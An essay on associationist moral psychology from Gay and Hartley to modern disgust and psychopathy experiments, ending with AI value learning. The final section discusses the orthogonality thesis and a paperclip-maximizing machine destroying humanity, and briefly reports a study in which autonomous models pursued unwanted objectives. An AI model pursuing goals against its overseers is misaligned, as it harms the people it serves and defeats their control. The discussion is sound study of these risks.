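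Gay agreed with Hutcheson that most people approve of virtuous actions without being able to give a reason, and that some act virtuously against their own interest. Schneewind (2012), in *John Gay*, presents Gay's essay as an attempt to reconcile Hutcheson's view of virtue with the belief that self-interest moves everyone. Hutcheson had inferred that God gave us a moral sense and a natural concern for other people. Gay thought the only support for this inference was the failure of every other explanation, so one successful explanation would make the moral sense unnecessary.

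### Four kinds of obligation

Gay first asked what the standard of virtue is. Like Paley after him, he noticed that moralists who gave different answers agreed almost perfectly about which actions are virtuous, and he suspected that they "only talk a different Language". Following Locke, he held that people put together compound moral ideas themselves, without copying anything outside the mind, so two careful writers can easily include different things in the same idea.

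Gay defines obligation as the necessity of doing or omitting something in order to be happy. He distinguishes four kinds:

| Obligation | What makes the person happy or unhappy | When it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | The ordinary consequences of the action | When a wrong action does the person no harm |
| Virtuous | Other people's esteem or dislike | When nobody finds out |
| Civil | The magistrate's authority | When no law applies or nobody enforces it |
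| Religious | God's authority | Never |

The last column spells out a step that Gay covers briefly: only God can make a person happy or miserable in every case. Since virtue obliges everyone in every case, its rule must be God's will. Gay then argues, much as Berkeley had, that God's only possible purpose in making people was their own happiness, so we learn his will by asking what makes mankind happy.

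Lustila (2017), in *John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism*, calls Gay the first utilitarian because he made universal happiness the aim of moral action. Lustila adds that the premise about God's purpose was more controversial than Gay admitted, since it departed from Presbyterian and other Reformed teaching. The label "utilitarian" fits Gay's standard of virtue better than his account of motives, because everyone in his theory ultimately pursues his own happiness. Lustila also concedes that the argument may beg the question, since Gay defines obligation in terms of happiness and then concludes that happiness is the standard. A follower of Clarke would certainly object to this step.

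### How a means becomes an end

Gay still has to explain why people approve of virtue without thinking about their own or anyone else's happiness. He compares the love of virtue with the love of money, which nobody is born with.

1. A man notices that money gets him things he enjoys.
2. He begins to take pleasure in having it, so he wants more and works for it.
3. Money and pleasure occur together so often that the thought of one brings up the other.
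4. He stops thinking about what the money is for. Having it now pleases him by itself, and he may live miserably to avoid spending it.

Gay says that such an association can last after we have forgotten what first joined the two things, and even after the connection between them has ended.

Gay thinks we come to love virtue in the same way. A child depends on other people for nearly everything, and she soon finds that kind and honest people make her life better. She takes pleasure in them and wants them to be happy. Later she likes kindness and honesty wherever she meets them, including in a history book, and has forgotten that they ever did her any good. Gay can therefore agree with Hutcheson that we admire heroes from distant ages without accepting his claim that we have a moral sense. We form some of these associations from our own experience and others by copying the likes and dislikes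 of people we admire.

Gay calls these settled likings "resting places". We stop at a principle that experience has already given us instead of working out each time how an action affects our happiness. Lustila explains that Gay also regarded this habitual knowledge as a kind of prejudice, which people rarely examine and find hard to get rid of. He thought Hutcheson had mistaken one of these resting places for an instinct.

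Envy is Gay's example of a bad feeling that people acquire by association. When two men compete for the same thing, one loses whenever the other wins. After enough such contests, a man may feel pain at his rival's good fortune even when he loses nothing by it. So association is not especially moral in itself. On Gay's view, it usually produces goodwill only because we need one another's help.

### Hartley's seven classes

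Hutcheson had argued that custom and education can't give us a wholly new idea, and he came to think that approval was probably a simple idea. David Hartley, a physician, offered an answer in *Observations on Man* (1749). Approval might feel simple but really be a mixture of many earlier pleasures, just as a medicine with many ingredients has a taste of its own in which nobody can pick out the separate flavours. White light also looks simple, though a prism shows that it contains all the colours.

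Hartley took the idea from Gay. He says at the start of his book that about eighteen years earlier he had heard that Gay "asserted the possibility of deducing all our intellectual pleasures and pains from association". Joseph Priestley reprinted this passage in *Hartley's theory of the human mind*. Hartley's basic law is that if a person has the sensations A, B and C together often enough, A alone will later bring up the ideas of B and C. He thought this happened because each sensation is a vibration in the nerves and brain that leaves a fainter one behind. His account of moral feelings doesn't depend on this physiology, and Priestley left most of it out of his abridgement. According to Romantic Circles, Hartley's ideas broadly influenced literature, medicine, education and reform after the abridgement appeared in 1775.

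The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hartley* sets out his seven classes of pleasure and pain:

| Class | What pleases or hurts us |
|---|---|
| Sensation | What happens to our bodies |
| Imagination | Things we look at, picture or study |
| Ambition | Other people's opinion of us |
| Self-interest | How well we are doing in our other pursuits |
| Sympathy | How other people are faring |
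| Theopathy | Our ideas of God, and of what he thinks of us |
| Moral sense | Virtue and vice, in ourselves and others |

Each class grows out of earlier ones and can then change them. In the encyclopedia's example, a child who likes looking into ponds comes to love studying pond life, and so sees more in every pond. Similarly, a man who comes to care about his neighbours may change his mind about what is in his own interest.

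### A child who learns to dislike lying

According to Hartley, adults tell children that virtue is beautiful and deserves reward, and that vice is shameful. The pleasure or pain that children already connect with these words then passes to the virtues and vices themselves.

1. She owns up, and her mother kisses her and gives her a sugared plum. Another time she denies it, and her mother sends her to bed hungry. These are pleasures and pains of sensation.
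2. Her mother says "honest girl" on the first occasion and "liar" on the second. After many repetitions the words alone please or hurt her. She also hears about the shepherd boy who cried wolf, and the thought of a lie begins to bring up the wolf.
3. Visitors praise her for telling the truth. She enjoys their good opinion and dreads losing it.
4. She finds that people lend things to a girl they trust.
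5. Someone lies to her brother and makes him cry, and his distress upsets her.
6. Her mother tells her that God hears every lie.

Thirty years later, Mary tells a hostess that she is ill to avoid a dull dinner. Nobody will find out, and the hostess won't much mind. Mary feels uneasy straight away, without thinking of the plum, the wolf or her brother, though each has contributed to the feeling. If anyone asks why, she says that lying is wrong.

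No real childhood is so orderly, but Hartley's theory requires only that lying and pain occur together often, in many different situations. This would help to explain why moral feelings are so strong and so hard to trace. James Mill, who developed the theory in the next century, argues in *The Acts of Our Fellow-Creatures* that nothing causes us as much pleasure and pain as what people do, so it isn't surprising that we feel strongly about it.

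It is harder to explain why Mary feels so differently about lying and slouching if her mother scolded her equally often for both. Hartley can say that she associates the two faults with different consequences, since her lying made her brother cry, while her slouching may only have lost her a few compliments.

Abraham Tucker, a country gentleman whose *The Light of Nature Pursued* began to appear in 1768, called it "translation" when satisfaction passes from the thing we wanted to whatever regularly gets it for us. Gay had illustrated this step with money. Paley admired Tucker and adopted this explanation of moral approval in his textbook.

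### Caius Toranius

In his chapter on the moral sense, Paley suggests an experiment that would decide between this theory and its rivals. It uses a story from the Roman writer Valerius Maximus. The triumvirs who ruled Rome had condemned the father of Caius Toranius to death, and he was in hiding. Caius, who had gone over to the triumvirs, told their officers where to find his father and how to recognise him. When they seized the old man, he asked at once whether his son was well and had satisfied his generals. One of the officers told him that his son had betrayed him, then stabbed him.

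Paley asks whether a person who had grown up without company, example or instruction would disapprove of Caius on hearing this story. He has in mind someone like the "wild boy" found in the woods of Hanover some sixty years earlier. According to Paley, anyone who believes in a moral sense, a natural conscience or an intuition of right and wrong must predict that the boy would disapprove, while anyone who thinks moral feelings come from experience must predict that he wouldn't.

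Paley realised that nobody was likely to carry out the experiment. Peter, the boy from Hanover, never learned to say more than a few words. The geologist Adam Sedgwick replied in the 1830s that the savage certainly wouldn't disapprove, because he couldn't understand the tale, or find a word for his abhorrence if he did understand it. *Conscience, or the Moral Faculty*, a chapter that also criticises Paley, objects that the case is too complex to test whether people's moral judgements agree, because judging it requires weighing motives accurately. Caius might, for instance, have thought he was serving his country.

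Sedgwick's objection is the better one, and teaching the boy to speak wouldn't remove it. To follow the story, he would have to know what a father is and what it is like to trust someone. People could hardly teach him this without looking after him, sometimes frightening him, and showing him what they liked and disliked. By then he would have acquired some of the associations the experiment was meant to exclude.

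Paley also attributes to believers in a moral sense a prediction they needn't make. Hutcheson thought the moral sense responds to motives, so he would expect the boy to disapprove only once the boy understood what Caius had done and why. Price could say the same about the understanding. They disagree with Gay about a boy who understands every fact in the story but has never gained from anyone's loyalty, suffered from anyone's treachery or heard either praised or blamed. Hutcheson would expect this boy to be disgusted, while Gay would expect him to feel nothing.

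Paley has no experiment to go on, so he relies on what he thinks probable. He points out that people have treated suicide as heroism in one age and as a crime in another, and that some admire a man for forgiving injuries while others call it meanness. Hutcheson would answer that these people disagree about the effects of such conduct. Paley also argues that association and imitation can produce everything the moral sense was supposed to explain. He cites an old miser with no family or friends to spend his money on, who is as delighted by a profit as he was on the day he opened his shop.

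Paley's conclusion is more cautious than his experiment might suggest. He says that either we have no moral instincts or we can't now tell them apart from prejudices and habits, so it isn't safe to argue from supposed moral instincts.

### Whether the origin of a feeling counts against it

Hutcheson also believed in association, but he usually treated it as a source of mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of people who come to dislike a wine because they have taken it with an emetic. Similarly, a collector may overrate a picture because he owns it. Hutcheson's remedy is to reflect on what is influencing us and discount whatever is irrelevant. He can recommend this because he thinks the wine has a taste of its own, which the memory of the emetic has spoiled. On Gay's theory, our approval of honesty consists of associations, so anyone who discounted all such associations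 would have no moral feelings left.

The theory need not discredit our moral feelings. Seven eights are fifty-six even if someone learned the multiplication table to get sugared plums. Hutcheson's moral sense has a history too, since he thought God gave it to us, and Burnet had asked how we could know that it was right. A feeling's history is worrying when we would have had the same feeling even if its object had been bad, and we have no independent way to check. We can check the multiplication table by counting, and Gay thinks we can check our moral feelings by asking what makes mankind happy.

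Gay's own example of the miser causes him more trouble. Most people think the miser is a fool because he still loves money when he no longer has any use for it. If the love of virtue is like that, someone who is honest when he gains nothing by it is making the same mistake. Gay can answer that virtue, unlike hoarded money, always leads to happiness because God rewards it, so the honest man has merely forgotten a good reason for being honest. But if there is no next life, the comparison with the miser is an argument against being honest when there is nothing to gain.

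Association also works the same way whether the training is good or bad. A boy in a family of smugglers could go through all of Mary's steps and end up ashamed of helping a customs officer. Hartley knew that association could produce bad results. He describes how a beaten child raises his hand to ward off a blow, and how, through a long series of substitutions, this gesture becomes the blow he strikes at a child when he is grown up.

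Hartley answers that bad characters are unstable. A person who lives for applause or money finds these pursuits frustrating, and their conflicts push him towards sympathy and the love of God. The moral sense comes from all the other pleasures and pains "as far as they are consistent with one another", with our nature and with the course of the world. Hartley says that it "carries its own authority" because it is "the sum total of all the rest", and can therefore turn the whole person against any part that resists it.

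Hartley's moral sense has authority because all our other motives strengthen it, whereas Butler's conscience, as the encyclopedia article *Moral Sense* puts it, has a right to rule us that doesn't depend on its power to move us. All the motives of Butler's sincere persecutor may also support his persecution, if his friends praise him and he believes that God is pleased. Hartley recognised that religious feeling can turn into "a bitter persecuting spirit". His confidence that everyone would eventually become loving and holy came from his belief in universal salvation as well as from his psychology.

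Paley thought we should stop treating such feelings as evidence. Aristotle had thought it self-evident that nature intended barbarians to be slaves, and Paley suspected that the merchants trading to the coast of Africa still did. He argued that people who base morality on instincts will find excuses for whatever they already do and will seldom reform it. This is his best argument against Hutcheson, and it works whether the feelings are inborn or acquired. It gives less support to calculating consequences instead, since the merchants could leave the slaves out of their calculations.

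If Mary reads Hartley and learns why she dislikes lying, her uneasiness may well survive. White light still looks white to someone who has used a prism, and Paley says that his miser may know perfectly well that the money is no use to him. John Stuart Mill, whose father James had brought him up on the principles of association, had reason to doubt that such feelings survive. He recalls in his *Autobiography* that at twenty he stopped caring about the aims he had lived for. He blamed the habit of analysis, which he thought strengthens our sense of real causes and effects but weakens associations that are merely a matter of feeling.

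If Mill was right, Mary's dislike of lying has a better chance of surviving examination than the smuggler's dislike of customs officers, because she will find that lies often do hurt people. But that finding supports her dislike only if she cares whether people are hurt, and Hartley would trace that concern to her childhood as well. She can test one feeling against the others, but none is free of associations, so none can serve as a test for all the rest.

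### What the borrower has left

Three of Gay's four obligations do not apply to the borrower in Hume's example of a secret loan. Keeping the money has no natural consequences that would hurt him, and secrecy protects him from the neighbours and the magistrate. Only God can still make him suffer for it. Gay's position so far is the same as Paley's, but his theory also explains why a borrower with a good upbringing will probably repay the money without thinking of God. Such a borrower has found honesty pleasant since childhood, and the idea of cheating even a miser makes him uneasy.

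If the borrower's children are hungry, this uneasiness may mislead him by Gay's own standard. Lustila compares Gay with modern act-utilitarians, who treat rules as useful guides but think the general happiness determines whether an action is right. On that reading, the borrower ought to keep the money if this really would produce more happiness, and his reluctance would be a resting place where he had stopped too soon. Butler thought judging this way was dangerous, and Lustila thinks Butler may have read Gay's essay.

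Under Gay's definition of obligation, a borrower who doesn't believe in God has no obligation to repay. Gay would have to tell him that his uneasiness about not repaying is left over from a time when dishonesty got him into trouble. The borrower would then be rather like the lender, who goes on hoarding money he has no use for. Paley saw that such a man might decide that the profit is worth the remorse. Paley thought a believer in moral instincts would have no further argument to give him, since only the man himself can judge how much the remorse hurts.

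Hartley could add that understanding where the remorse comes from won't necessarily free the borrower from it, so he may still be happier if he repays. Even that reason doesn't apply to the knave, who had a different childhood and doesn't feel this remorse.

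## What experiments show about feeling and reason in moral judgement

Psychologists have since run many experiments on moral judgement, though nobody could carry out Paley's, on a boy who had grown up without company. Some of these psychologists regard themselves as Hume's heirs. The best known, Jonathan Haidt, argued in 2001 that a quick feeling usually causes the moral judgement, and that people then look for reasons to support it.

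### Bad smells and bitter drinks

If feeling produces moral judgement, people who feel worse should judge the same facts more harshly. Most tests of this idea use disgust. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, explain that anger usually includes the thought that someone has done wrong, so making people angry may also make them morally critical. A rotting carcass, by contrast, disgusts people without any such thought.

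In the first published experiment of this kind, in 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read one ordinary word, such as "often". These people condemned a misdeed more severely when its description contained the word. Simone Schnall and colleagues reported in 2008 that a foul smell had a similar effect, and that a filthy desk did too, but only for people who paid close attention to their bodily sensations.

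Landy and Goodwin combined 50 such experiments, 19 of them unpublished. They measured the effect by *d*, the difference between the average judgements of the disgusted group and the comparison group, divided by the typical spread of individual judgements. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. They found an effect of 0.11, which accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in judgements. The effect was 0.17 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. When they adjusted for studies that seemed to be missing from the published record, the effect fell to roughly zero (−0.01).

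They think even 0.11 is probably too high. Someone who fills in a questionnaire at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter for not cleaning it. If so, he begins the task already disapproving of somebody, and the experiment no longer isolates the effect of disgust.

Tastes and smells produced larger effects than pictures or imagined scenes. In 2011, Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water, and asked them to judge six characters, including a politician who takes bribes and a man who eats his dead dog. According to *Moral Intuitions and Emotions*, a set of university lecture notes, people who had the bitter drink gave an average wrongness rating of 78 out of 100, compared with 62 for those who had water.

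Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated this experiment eleven times with 1,137 people. Moral judgement scores averaged 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the sweet drink, fruit punch. People rated the bitter drink 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness. In one analysis it produced harsher judgements than water, but it never produced harsher judgements than the punch.

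A newer survey, Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini's *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025), found a larger effect. It combined 101 studies and found an effect of 0.40, on a scale almost identical to *d*. However, 40 of these studies measured how easily disgusted people are in general, so they weren't experiments on feeling. For temporary disgust the effect was 0.30, still much larger than Landy and Goodwin's. Salvo and colleagues found no clear sign of publication bias using the usual statistical tests.

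Even so, Landy and Goodwin's estimate seems the better guide to whether a stray feeling changes a moral judgement. Salvo and colleagues left out unpublished work, and their list includes Eskine's small experiment but not the eleven repetitions. They also counted a wider range of outcomes, such as political attitudes and willingness to trust others. When a study covered several kinds of wrongdoing, they chose one partly using their own theory about which kinds have most to do with disgust. They acknowledge that their results varied enormously from study to study.

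A bolder claim is that disgust can make people condemn innocent actions. Landy and Goodwin found a small effect of this kind (0.21), but from only 13 studies. *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* reports two later experiments, with 87 and 510 people, whose results favoured the view that disgust does not affect judgements of either innocent or wrong actions.

People who are easily disgusted tend to judge moral wrongs more severely. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of 0.23 in data from 72,443 people. But this doesn't show that disgust causes severity. As Landy and Goodwin point out, a severe person may notice more of the dog mess other people leave, and so be disgusted more often. *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* adds that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts severe moral judgements, and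 that easily disgusted people are more extreme in judging things unrelated to right and wrong. They may react strongly to everything.

Disgust may affect what people think of someone's character more than what they think of his actions. In an experiment in *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* (2024), 275 people read about John, who snacks on either crisps or dead skin from his feet, and who then commits an offence such as shoplifting. They rated the skin-eater's character as more immoral (4.6 out of 7, against 3.7) but didn't rate his offence as significantly worse. This result is relevant to Hutcheson and Hume, who thought we judge actions as signs of character. But it isn't clear that the readers' own disgust caused the harsher ratings. In a second experiment, people reported feeling no more disgusted when the offender had revolting habits than when he had odd ones, so they may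 instead have drawn an unfavourable conclusion about his character from his habits.

These results count against the view that a moral judgement is just a bad feeling attached to whatever we happen to be judging. They are much less damaging to the eighteenth-century sentimentalists. Hutcheson's moral sense responds to a person's motives, and a smell in the room is no evidence of those. He also recommended discounting irrelevant influences on our feelings, which is the purpose of Hume's general point of view and Smith's impartial spectator too. If people mostly ignore a foul taste when they judge a politician, they are doing roughly what these writers recommended.

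The experiments don't show that Clarke and Price were right either, because they don't test the feelings that bribery itself arouses. Salvo and colleagues found, from 78 studies, that reading about or witnessing wrongdoing makes people feel disgust (0.55). But Reid and Hutcheson disagreed about whether the judgement or the feeling comes first, and measuring the disgust afterwards can't show which of them is right.

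### Condemning without a reason

Haidt's other evidence came from a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once on holiday, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy put the story to thirty students in an unpublished study of 2000. At first 80% said that the pair had done wrong. An interviewer then challenged every reason they gave, for example by reminding them about the contraception. At the end only 32% thought that it was all right. Many of the others still said that it was wrong but admitted that they couldn't explain why, which Haidt called "moral dumbfounding".

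Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that most readers don't believe the assurance that no harm will follow. A reader who knows something about families may reasonably doubt that two siblings will have no regrets, even when told so, and that doubt is a reason to disapprove. In their own version, they looked for people who had no such reason left and found 14. Only three of them still disapproved, and only one of the three did so in the stubborn, puzzled way that Haidt had described.

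Some evidence supports the other side. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* describe an experiment in which Haidt and his colleagues had people do a demanding mental task while discussing such stories. The task more often left them unable to give reasons, but it didn't change their verdicts. This suggests that they hadn't reached the verdicts by the kind of reasoning the task disrupted, though they may have had reasons and been too busy to put them into words.

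If dumbfounding is real and common, it would count against the view that ordinary people deduce their moral judgements from principles. But Price thought that we perceive some wrongs immediately, so he would expect people to run out of reasons. The interviews therefore can't distinguish a person who feels that incest is wrong from one who sees that it is. Running out of reasons also doesn't show that the judgement is mistaken, since most people couldn't say much in defence of the claim that pain is bad.

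Royzman, Geoffrey Goodwin and Robert Leeman ran another experiment, which presented choices in which someone had to commit incest to prevent a serious harm. Landy and Goodwin report that people's verdicts followed their beliefs about which choice would do least harm, not whether they felt more disgust or sympathy. This supports Hume's remark that reason has to trace the effects of an action before we judge it, but it doesn't explain why anybody cares about harm.

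### Offenders and patients who feel less

Hume said that we detest Nero because we have feelings that Nero had lost. If moral distinctions depend on feeling, someone who has never had such feelings should be unable to draw those distinctions except by copying other people. Psychopathic offenders are the obvious people to test. Clinicians call people psychopathic if they show little remorse, fear or concern for others, and usually identify them from interviews and criminal records.

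In 1995 James Blair tested ten psychopathic and ten other inmates of British secure hospitals. He asked whether it would be all right for a child to hit another child, or to talk in class, if the teacher allowed it. Most people, including young children, say that hitting would still be wrong but talking wouldn't. The psychopathic inmates didn't make this distinction and said that both would still be wrong. Blair suspected that they were trying to impress the staff with their respect for rules. They also mentioned the victim's suffering less often than the other inmates did.

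In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed the incentive to call every act wrong. They told 109 prisoners that other people had judged half the acts on a list to be wrong even without a rule against them, and asked the prisoners to pick out those acts. A prisoner's overall psychopathy score didn't predict how well he did, but his intelligence and some components of the score did. In 2018 Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld combined the available studies of psychopathy and moral judgement and found only weak connections between the two.

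These results suggest that there are people like Hume's sensible knave, who know what counts as wrong and aren't much troubled by it. They also seem to count against the premise in Hume's argument from motivation that moral judgements move us by themselves, and to fit better with Reid's view that a person can take moral advice or leave it. But Hume could reply that a prisoner might pass the 2012 test by knowing what other people condemn, as a colour-blind man may know that people call tomatoes red. Psychopathic prisoners also have some feeling, so their success doesn't show what a person with none could do.

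Damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes can weaken guilt and sympathy while leaving intelligence intact. In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues asked six patients with this damage, twelve patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people to judge fifty imaginary situations. In one, a group of people hiding from soldiers will die unless someone smothers a crying baby. The six patients were more willing than the others to approve of actions like this, which save more lives but require someone to do something terrible. They answered most other questions normally.

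Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel objected in 2008 that many of the dilemmas didn't really set the general good against a moral rule, so the patients' answers don't establish that, freed from feeling, they calculated the greatest happiness. Even where the dilemmas did pose that conflict, the finding suggests that feeling affects a few very painful choices, and that people still make most moral distinctions when it weakens. Butler might take this as a sign that people need their horror of killing the innocent, while Bentham might say that only the patients were thinking clearly. Brain scans can't settle that disagreement, because they don't show whether it is right to smother the baby.

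Hume's strongest position was that we couldn't have discovered vice in the first place without feeling anything. Adults who suffer brain damage have had decades of normal feeling to learn from, so their later judgements can't refute him. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio described a man injured as an adult who reasoned well about moral problems in the laboratory but managed his own life disastrously. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues, including Damasio, described two young adults who had been injured before they were sixteen months old. Both behaved badly and reasoned poorly about moral problems, as Hume would predict. But there were only two of them, and they had also failed to learn from punishment, which Hartley would have thought a sufficient explanation.

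### Working out a rule from examples

Shaun Nichols and colleagues proposed in 2016 that children learn moral rules by something closer to good statistical reasoning than to Hartley's association. They asked why people usually think causing a harm is worse than letting it happen, when hardly any parents explain the difference.

Suppose a child sees adults scold people for dropping litter on three occasions. The rule might forbid only dropping litter, or it might also forbid walking past litter that somebody else has dropped. Imagine there are ten ways to break the rule by dropping litter and ten by leaving it. If the rule covered both, and the three cases were chosen at random, the chance that all three would involve dropping would be ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. If the rule covered only dropping, all three would have to involve dropping. So the examples favour the narrower rule by eight to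 one, before we account for how likely each rule seemed at the start. Statisticians call this the size principle, because evidence that fits both hypotheses counts more strongly for the one that covers fewer possibilities.

Nichols and colleagues gave adults examples of people breaking unfamiliar rules. When every example was something a person had done, the adults took the rule to forbid only doing it. When some examples were of people letting the same thing happen, they took the rule to forbid that too. In recordings of parents talking to small children, the researchers found that nearly all the parents' corrections were about something the child had done. A sensible learner with this evidence would conclude that most rules are about actions.

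Of the eighteenth-century writers, Smith gets the most support from these results, since these adults formed their rules by induction, much as he described. Gay and Hartley were right that ordinary experience can produce a moral distinction that feels inborn, but they may have been wrong about how. Someone who merely associated litter with scolding would have no particular reason to notice that nobody had ever been scolded for walking past it. The results also offer another explanation for the distinction between injuring people and failing to help them, which Butler treated as part of our nature.

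This kind of experiment supports Clarke less than it might seem to, because the adults used reason to discover which rule somebody else was enforcing, and Clarke wanted reason to discover whether the rule is right. Smith also thought that our first perceptions of right and wrong come from feeling. The experiment can't test that, because the experimenters tell people at the start which acts break the rule.

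One might still think that moral intuitions deserve more trust if people learn the rules behind them by sound reasoning. Haidt's students looked irrational because they couldn't defend their verdicts. But if they had correctly inferred a rule from good evidence and then forgotten the evidence, they would be no more irrational than someone who knows that Lima is the capital of Peru but has forgotten where he learned it.

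Sound reasoning from a poor sample gives poor results. The boy who grew up among smugglers sees adults condemn people who help the customs officers, but never sees them condemn a man for cheating the revenue. By the size principle, he should infer a rule against informing and no rule against smuggling. He has made no mistake, since those are the rules of his village. Children in honest families don't get a random sample of wrongs either. Parents correct what they happen to see and what annoys them, and they seldom scold a young child for failing to help the starving. A child could reason equally well from this and conclude that letting people starve is permissible.

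## What these arguments imply for machines that learn values from people

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, resemble the boy in the smuggling village because they too pick up values from whatever sample of human behaviour they get. Developers first train a model to predict the next words in billions of human-written texts. They then ask people to choose the better of two answers, and adjust the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. Developers may also have a model grade its own answers against written principles, and reward the answers that match.

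### Intelligence without good aims

Hume argued that reason finds the means to our ends but never sets the ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* calls this analogous to Hume's thesis but narrower, because it is about intelligence and goals rather than reason and morality. In the usual example, a machine far cleverer than any human turns the whole world, including the people in it, into paperclips, because its only goal is to make as many as possible.

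The words "more or less" matter because, as *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) explains, a complicated goal may need a fairly complicated mind. A thermostat, for example, is too simple to have prison reform as a goal.

Hume's view supports the thesis by removing one reason to expect intelligent machines to be good, namely that they would discover what is good and therefore want it. But Hume also thought that human nature gives nearly everyone some concern for other people, and a machine need not be built to have that concern.

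Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers two critics of the orthogonality thesis, Müller and Cannon. They argue that a machine that surpassed us in almost every field would also surpass us in ethical reasoning, so it would see that killing everyone for the sake of paperclips is wrong and change its goal. Häggström replies that the machine's only standard for comparing two goals is the goal it already has. If it considered preserving ecosystems instead, it would judge both goals by how many paperclips they would produce, and would nearly always keep its old one. He allows for odd exceptions. For the sake of the paperclips, it would change its goal if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy it unless it did so, and promised to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips in return.

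Price would object that this assumes the machine has nothing to judge by except its goal, and Häggström admits that part of his reasoning is circular in this way. He says his argument fails if three claims are all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that discovers them will act on them. Price held something close to all three. Clarke held the first two but thought people can see what is right and refuse to do it. A machine might therefore understand Clarke's ethics perfectly and still go on making paperclips. It would be rather like Hume's sensible knave, who knows why people condemn him but isn't moved by it.

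Häggström doubts that all three are true, and points out that they might not save us even if they are. Bostrom has considered the possibility that pleasure is the only thing that matters. In that case, a machine that acted on the moral truth would have a reason to replace us with matter that produces more pleasure per kilogram. Butler and Price denied that happiness is all that matters, so they would expect such a machine to leave us alone.

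### Whether knowledge brings values with it

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) denies that the thesis applies to language models. He argues that an agent could never finish deciding what to do if it first built a neutral picture of the world and then scored every possible sequence of actions. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer using a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10<sup>2000</sup> possible versions. A working mind therefore needs a way to pick out what is relevant immediately, and Heylighen thinks values do this.

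Heylighen says that knowledge and values evolved together in animals, while language models acquire both from human writing. Authors usually write what their readers will find morally acceptable, so a plausible continuation of a text is usually a decent one too. If someone asks a model to design the most productive paperclip factory, he says, there is no chance it will propose human flesh as a raw material.

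This argument shows that an intelligent agent needs some values, but they needn't be good ones. A burglar looking at a house also notices only what is relevant to him, such as the windows and the dog. Hume could accept that our passions direct our attention. The enormous number of possible sequences is no more of a problem for an agent with a bad goal than for one with a good goal, because both have just as many to consider and both can rely on rules of thumb.

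Heylighen is more persuasive about what today's models are probably like than about what kinds of mind are possible, which is the subject of the orthogonality thesis. Even about today's models, the evidence is mixed. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri 2026) cites a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues, in which leading models that could act with some independence pursued unwanted objectives far more often than supervised tests had suggested. Heylighen also warns that if AI agents could copy themselves and vary, they might evolve values that conflict with ours, so a system's history matters to him at least as much as its intelligence.

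Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, makes a more modest case for connecting moral sensitivity with intelligence. If engineers add a list of moral principles to an already intelligent system, someone could presumably delete the list and leave the intelligence intact. But if the system learns to notice what matters morally while learning about people generally, removing that sensitivity might damage much else it has learned.

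Railton compares this kind of learning to the way children learn language. Small children work out grammar from the speech around them with little teaching, and machines have begun to extract it from large bodies of text without having it programmed in. He suggests that machines might learn to recognize the morally relevant features of a situation in the same way. By nine months, infants can tell what someone is trying to do, and at three or four, children question rules they think are harmful or unfair, even when the rules come from people in authority. The boy in the smuggling village would need this last ability to question what he had learned.

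Learned sensitivity has a clear advantage over listed rules, because nobody can list every case in advance. But noticing that someone is in pain is different from caring about it. Railton says a machine needn't feel what others feel, as long as it can model their states of mind and gives their goals some weight for their own sake when it decides what to do. Hume would ask where that weight comes from, since a skilled torturer can model his victim's state of mind accurately without giving the victim's goals any weight. Railton points out that psychopaths tend to have trouble with attention, self-control and foreseeing bad outcomes, and that manipulative people can exploit a community of inquirers but couldn't build one. This is some evidence that groups do better when their members are trustworthy, but it doesn't show that an intelligent member would never gain by cheating.

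### From what people prefer to what is right

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that developers couldn't infer what a machine ought to do from even a perfect record of everyone's preferences. That inference would be like arguing that because few people tell the truth, it is ethical not to. They call this mistake the naturalistic fallacy, G. E. Moore's term, but it is close to the one Hume complained about when moralists slid from "is" to "ought".

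*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) gives two examples of systems that imitate people. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users, and when they sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied in kind. An experimental robotic wheelchair learned from pedestrians to keep to the right, but on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle. The paper traces some of the confusion about value alignment to the word "values", which can mean either what people care about or the principles they ought to follow. Researchers can discover only the first by observation.

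Kim and colleagues reject the premise that machines ought to have our values, though they accept that adding it would make the argument valid. Most people cheat a little, and people don't want all the values they observe in others. In the 2019 paper, they add that whole societies have condoned slavery. Developers who remove the bad examples from the training data are relying on ethical principles of their own, which they should state and defend.

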